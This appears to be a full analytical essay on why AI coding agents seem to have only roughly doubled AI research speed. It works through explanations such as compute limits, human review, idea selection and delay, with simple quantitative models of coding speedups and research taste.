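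The effect of review follows Amdahl's law. If coding took 57% of research time and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, research would go twice as fast. Some of Owen's interviewees said they spent close to that share of their working days on coding. So a doubling fits a limit set by review as well as it fits a shortage of compute.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Under Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make such a company's research at most 2.3 times as fast, because the remaining 43% of the work would take as long as before. If the loss comes from the weight of compute, making labour 100 times as productive would still make progress 4.6 times as fast. Research that sped up to well over 2.3 times its original pace would be evidence against the first explanation, unless AI systems had meanwhile taken over some of the remaining work.

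**Selection** is the explanation that matters most to people who think good ideas are scarce. Agents let a team test more ideas, but the additional ideas may be worse. In a discussion of Kwa's argument, one reader said that people using agents can test more product ideas at lower cost but find good ones about as often as before. If the number of good ideas stays the same while the number of tests rises, a smaller share of tests succeed and progress does not speed up.

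The good ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI asked specialists about the ideas behind two of its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though AI had helped carry them out. Some who worked on the first and largest stage of training said they had developed solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

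This complicates the natural test, since AI may have sped up progress partly by improving the ideas. The effect is probably still small. Staff at OpenAI thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, and McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic tested models on choosing what to do next in a research session, and the results suggest that they are getting better at it. One OpenAI researcher thought that people's advantage was real but wasn't at all sure it would last.

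Delay must account for part of the difference. Even an improvement found in an afternoon has to pass the larger tests and then wait for the next model to finish training. Three of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study finished training between July and October 2026. Someone looking only at released models could have concluded that progress hadn't sped up since Mythos Preview. If delay is important, progress should keep accelerating for some months even if the agents stop improving.

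It can't explain everything, though. Coding agents were already doing much of the work at Anthropic in late 2025, and the models that finished training in the autumn of 2026 should have benefited from nearly a year of their work.

It is quite likely that all five explanations are partly right. The public evidence is too weak for me to make a useful guess about how much each one matters, but some have better support than others. Overstated gains have the best support, because people misjudged their own speed in a randomised trial, and answers to one survey question imply much smaller gains than the polls do. Delay has good support from the dates of the models. The evidence for compute, review and selection comes mostly from what staff say, and a doubling is compatible with any of these three.

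### Records that would settle it

The laboratories could find out which explanation matters most from records they already keep or could easily collect:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Overstated gains | On randomly chosen tasks, teams without agents do nearly as well |
| Compute | Experiments that are ready to run wait for chips |
| Human review | Finished experiments and code wait for people to check them |
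| Selection | The hit rate falls as the number of tests rises |
| Delay | Improvements that have passed their tests wait months to enter a finished model |

The hit rate would be especially useful for deciding whether good ideas are plentiful. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas a quarter without agents and finds five improvements, then tests 400 a quarter with agents. If it now finds 20, it had plenty of good ideas and lacked only the means to test them. If it finds six, it had already been testing nearly all of its good ideas. The team would have to use the same standard of success throughout and count large improvements separately, since one large improvement may be worth more than all the small ones.

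Waiting times are harder to interpret. When chips are scarce, researchers stop proposing large experiments, so a short queue doesn't prove that there is enough compute. The kind of experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would avoid this problem, especially if some teams received extra reviewers instead of extra compute. It would be expensive, but OpenAI's researchers claim to know roughly how much compute their agents are worth, and the company could test that claim.

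METR saw some of the relevant records at Anthropic, including estimates of how much AI had sped up research and how much particular people had contributed. However, METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. OpenAI wants governments to require laboratories to report how much AI is speeding up their research.

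## What an automated researcher would have to supply

Until laboratories publish records like these, simple models can give some idea of what faster coding and better judgement would each be worth.

### Saving time

Suppose a research cycle is 5% choosing ideas, 45% coding and debugging, 40% waiting for runs and 10% analysing results. The 45% is invented but plausible, since some of the people Owen interviewed for Epoch AI described jobs in which good engineering agents might take over half their hours.

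If a fraction *f* of the cycle becomes *s* times as fast, and the hit rate rises by a factor of *h*, the number of successes in a given time rises by a factor of

h / (1 − f + f/s)

For coding, *f* is 0.45, which gives these results:

| Change | Successes in a given time |
|---|---|
| Coding ten times as fast | 1.68 times |
| Instant coding | 1.82 times |
| Twice the hit rate | 2 times |
| Coding ten times as fast and twice the hit rate | 3.36 times |

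Doubling the hit rate therefore helps more than making coding instant. A team that already codes ten times as fast could spend almost 13 times as long choosing its ideas before the delay cancelled out the gain from doubling its hit rate. But if 1 in 20 ideas works now, even perfect selection would bring at most 20 times as many successes per experiment.

The formula assumes that researchers do nothing while their experiments run, but in practice they can start another project. People's work takes up 60% of the illustrative cycle. Tenfold faster coding would cut this to 19.5% of the original cycle time, so each person could handle about three times as many projects. The same coding system could therefore triple output at a laboratory with enough chips to run three times as many experiments, but add nothing at one whose chips are already fully occupied.

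### Picking the most promising idea

The value of better selection depends on how many ideas there are and how accurately a judge can score them. Suppose the true values of ideas follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores have a correlation of *r* with those values. The judge is guessing if *r* is 0 and always right if *r* is 1.

On average, an idea's true value is *r* times its score. The highest-scoring of *N* ideas therefore has an expected true value of *r* times the expected maximum of *N* random draws. That maximum is 2.51 for 100 ideas and 3.24 for 1,000.

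| Number of ideas | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

With a weak judge, having ten times as many ideas raises the expected value of the chosen one from 0.50 to 0.65. Doubling the judge's accuracy instead raises it from 0.50 to 1.00. To reach 1.00 through more ideas alone, the laboratory would need about two million different ideas, and current AI systems struggle to produce that many distinct ones.

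More testing can make up for a poor judge. If a team picks ten ideas at random and measures their values accurately, the best will be worth 1.54 on average, which is more than a single idea chosen from 1,000 with an *r* of 0.4.

Foster and colleagues' tests of a research agent give a rough idea of how good AI judges are. At each step, the agent could choose among 15 candidate solutions. To measure how much perfect choices would improve on random ones, they ran every candidate and kept the best, without counting the extra runs against the agent's time limit. A model that judged the candidates by reasoning alone achieved about 40% of that improvement, and one that ran small pilot experiments first achieved about 70%.

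In the simple model, that share equals *r*. The comparison is loose, because the agent made many choices in a row and each one affected the next. But better choices did save time. With either kind of judge, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it otherwise achieved in 24, so it was about 1.6 times as fast. That speedup is close to the one from tenfold faster coding in the illustrative cycle.

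In separate tests on pairs of solutions, a model identified the better one 79% of the time after five minutes of pilot experiments, and only 84% of the time after four hours. Running pilot experiments is part of execution, but it also helps a laboratory choose what to pursue, so making coding easier can improve its choices as well as its speed.

### Learning to judge from experience

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings, such as pretraining a small language model or making a finished model run faster, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would help. In the five settings where they gave the model records of earlier experiments from the same setting, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

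Rank correlation is close to *r* in the simple model. For a laboratory choosing one idea from 16, such an improvement would help about as much as having ten times as many ideas.

Experience mattered more than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in one setting, the worst model with records did better than the best model without them. Letting Opus 5 reason for much longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the correlation to 0.89.

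A laboratory that runs more experiments builds up more of these records, so AI systems that make experiments easy to code might improve selection indirectly, even if they are not especially good at it themselves. But when an agent chose 24 experiments over several rounds, giving it the records at the start improved its best result by only 16%.

Records from other settings can also mislead. Nanochat, one of the settings, already used the Muon optimiser. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help here too. The variant made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records, presumably because it could infer from the description that Nanochat already had most of the benefit.

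Most of these experiments tested fairly small changes to small models and had a clear score, so correlations would probably be lower than 0.5 to 0.8 for decisions about which research direction to spend a year on.

### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

A normal distribution has few extreme values, so it may understate how much the best ideas are worth. If the *logarithm* of an idea's value is normally distributed instead, with a standard deviation of 2, about one idea in 1,000 is worth nearly 500 times the median idea.

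If a judge chooses from 100 such ideas and *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the logarithm of value, the chosen idea is worth 2.6 times as much as the average one at an *r* of 0.2, nearly 6 times at 0.4 and about 20 times at 0.8. With 1,000 ideas and an *r* of 0.2, it is worth 3.4 times as much. Each doubling of *r* helps more than the last, and better judgement raises the value of the chosen idea much more than additional ideas do.

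This assumes that judges are as good at recognising exceptional ideas as ordinary ones, which may be badly wrong. Suppose one idea in 1,000 would transform the field and looks no different from the rest. A judge who ranks ordinary ideas perfectly would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one that would. Testing ten ideas gives about a 1% chance of including at least one, testing 100 gives about 10%, and testing 1,000 gives 63%. If tests can reveal an idea's value, execution is then almost the only thing that helps, as it was for the team with 40 candidates and no good judge.

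### Can people go on supplying the judgement?

Writing for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark argued that automating execution is enough for large gains, because people can then steer more work. In the illustrative cycle, human work makes up 60% of the total, and choosing ideas makes up 5%. If AI systems did the rest of the human work, each researcher could choose ideas for 12 times as many projects.

They also describe a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, but a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They are describing organisations in general, not only AI research. But if each AI researcher ran 100 times as many projects, the time for choosing each idea would have to fall to about an eighth of what it was. Either people would choose more hastily or AI systems would have to do some of the choosing.

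This view assumes that there are enough good projects waiting to be done and enough chips to run them. The first assumption seems reasonable in some fields. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that AI safety research has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They know this work well, but exciting directions may not turn out to be good ones.

A laboratory could test whether execution limits progress by letting its researchers direct many more projects with AI help. If they produced few additional improvements even with chips available, the case for automating execution alone would be much weaker.

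Kwa's forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, even though it leaves out superhuman research taste. This might seem to support Favaro and Clark. Kwa uses the same formula for time savings, treats automated tasks as instant, and guesses that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research by January 2026, which would make labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive.

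However, the forecast doesn't separate coding from choosing what to try. Kwa thinks there is no sharp line between the early stages of research taste and the planning that coding requires, so a system that automated 99% of the work would presumably do much of the choosing too.

Automation also accounts for only part of the predicted growth. In the model, research output is proportional to

[L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

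where L is human labour, C is compute and *f* is the automated share of tasks. Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With 99% automation, the first term rises by a factor of 100^α, or roughly 1.6 to 5 times, compared with no automation. METR notes that compute contributes more to the growth in output than labour does. The forecast therefore depends heavily on laboratories continuing to buy far more chips.

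### Automating research taste

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, treats research taste as a separate skill. Taste here means how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, including how well they learn from the result. The group's model multiplies taste by experiment throughput, much as you would multiply a hit rate by the number of tests to get the number of successes.

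In August 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each estimated that a top researcher gets 4 times as much value from an experiment as a median one. Their colleague Brendan Halstead estimated 4.35 times. In the model, the top researcher is at about the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median. With a multiplier of 4, each standard deviation of taste makes an experiment about 56% more valuable.

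Another parameter sets how quickly AI taste improves as training compute grows and algorithms get better, with higher values meaning faster improvement. Lifland estimates it at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. Lifland had recently raised his estimate from 2.1, and his estimate of the other parameter from 3.7, after seeing unpublished work by P-Zero Research. Halstead reported that in P-Zero's preliminary results, Opus 5 had about the same taste as human experts on tasks with verifiable results.

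These are still mainly informed guesses. Everyone in the group relies on the same model, and two of the three were influenced by the same unpublished evaluation, so their similar numbers are not strong evidence.

The illustrative cycle shows why taste might matter. The forecasters define an Automated Coder as an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo thinks this corresponds to coding about 20 times as fast as without AI, compared with about twice as fast now. But in the cycle, coding 20 times as fast would bring only 1.75 times as many successes. If better taste also made every experiment four times as valuable, research would go 7 times as fast.

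If AI research taste keeps improving beyond that of the best human researchers, it could start a feedback loop in which better taste leads to better algorithms, and those algorithms produce AI systems with better taste. The loop would accelerate without more compute only if taste improved faster than new improvements became harder to find.

The loop depends on how much taste can improve beyond that of the best researchers. In the simple selection model, a judge with an *r* of 0.4 could become at most 2.5 times as good, because *r* can't exceed 1. Any further gains would have to come from better ideas. If the best researchers are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, superhuman taste may not help much. The potential gain could be much larger if taste also includes designing more informative experiments.

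Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* mentions training time as another obstacle, since each new generation of AI may take months to train. Good judgement can mean fewer failed runs, but the final run still takes time. Forethought thinks better algorithms could also make training faster.

One could test how much taste matters by giving top and average researchers the same coding agents and compute, then comparing what they discover. If the two groups did about equally well, a multiplier of 4 would look much too high. The claim that AI companies *must* automate taste would also be wrong if research kept accelerating greatly while people still made the choices and got no better at them.

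### Waiting for a new concept

Sutskever expects progress to depend on new ideas about how AI systems should learn. If he is right, both kinds of automation are less likely to be enough, because an AI system might choose very well among known methods but never come up with the concept that replaces them.

This view is right only if current methods stop improving before they produce a system that can do AI research without people, and if faster experiments and better selection can't find a replacement for those methods. The doctoral student who told Field that nobody can recognise a field-changing idea beforehand gave a reason to believe the second condition. Anthropic doubts the first because no capability it can measure has levelled off.

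Kwa thinks progress would stall only if growth in compute and staff slowed, nobody found a better architecture, and laboratories ran out of new things to spend resources on, all at the same time. Laboratories have already expanded from pretraining to learning from human feedback, training agents through trial and error, and letting models reason for longer. METR's forecast suggests that one or two more such expansions might be enough to keep progress going.

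Some of the disagreement is therefore about how new an idea has to be. Training models to reason was a simple idea that created a new way to use compute, and AI systems might find another like it by trying variations. Sutskever is looking for a more fundamental idea that would let AI systems learn as reliably as people do.

If current methods keep improving until AI systems do all the research, his view is wrong. If an AI system discovers the new concept, he would be right that the field needed it, but people would not have had to supply it. A long slowdown despite more compute and many more experiments would support his view. But CSET, the Georgetown centre whose workshop Toner and colleagues described, thinks it may be difficult to detect an extremely rapid acceleration in advance or to rule one out.

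### What is scarce in different kinds of research

Whether execution, selection or new concepts matter most depends on the kind of research. The three kinds in the table overlap, and a frontier laboratory does all of them.

| Kind of research | Feedback | What is scarce | What an AI system would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a known method | A clear score, often within hours | Experiment compute | Reliable execution and reasonable choices |
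| Open-ended projects | Slow and open to dispute | Judgement about questions and evidence | Selection, and knowing when to trust a result or give up |
| New paradigms | Weak or misleading at first | The concept, and early evidence that it works | Original ideas, and reasons to pursue them before the results are good |

In tuning, more chips or better-chosen experiments would help most, but someone still has to make sure that a better score means a better model.

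Open-ended projects are harder to define than they sound. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another Claude model judging success. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, when an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. The cause was unknown beforehand, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped.

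A project on why a model deceives its users has no equally obvious finishing point. Researchers have to decide what would count as an explanation and which experiments would support it. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers were judging decisions of this kind when they rejected the work of agents that had done all the engineering. Judgement here is also hard to train or even measure, because *r* is a correlation with the true value of an idea, and people may not agree on that value for years.

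New paradigms have very few past examples to learn from, and records of experiments within the old paradigm may mislead. The starting point changes much more than it did in Nanochat. A new approach also has to compete with one that thousands of people have spent years improving, so its first results may well be worse. Fast execution can help a small team catch up sooner by letting it fix bugs and find good settings more quickly. But an automated researcher, like a human team, would still have to decide whether to continue while the old method keeps performing better.
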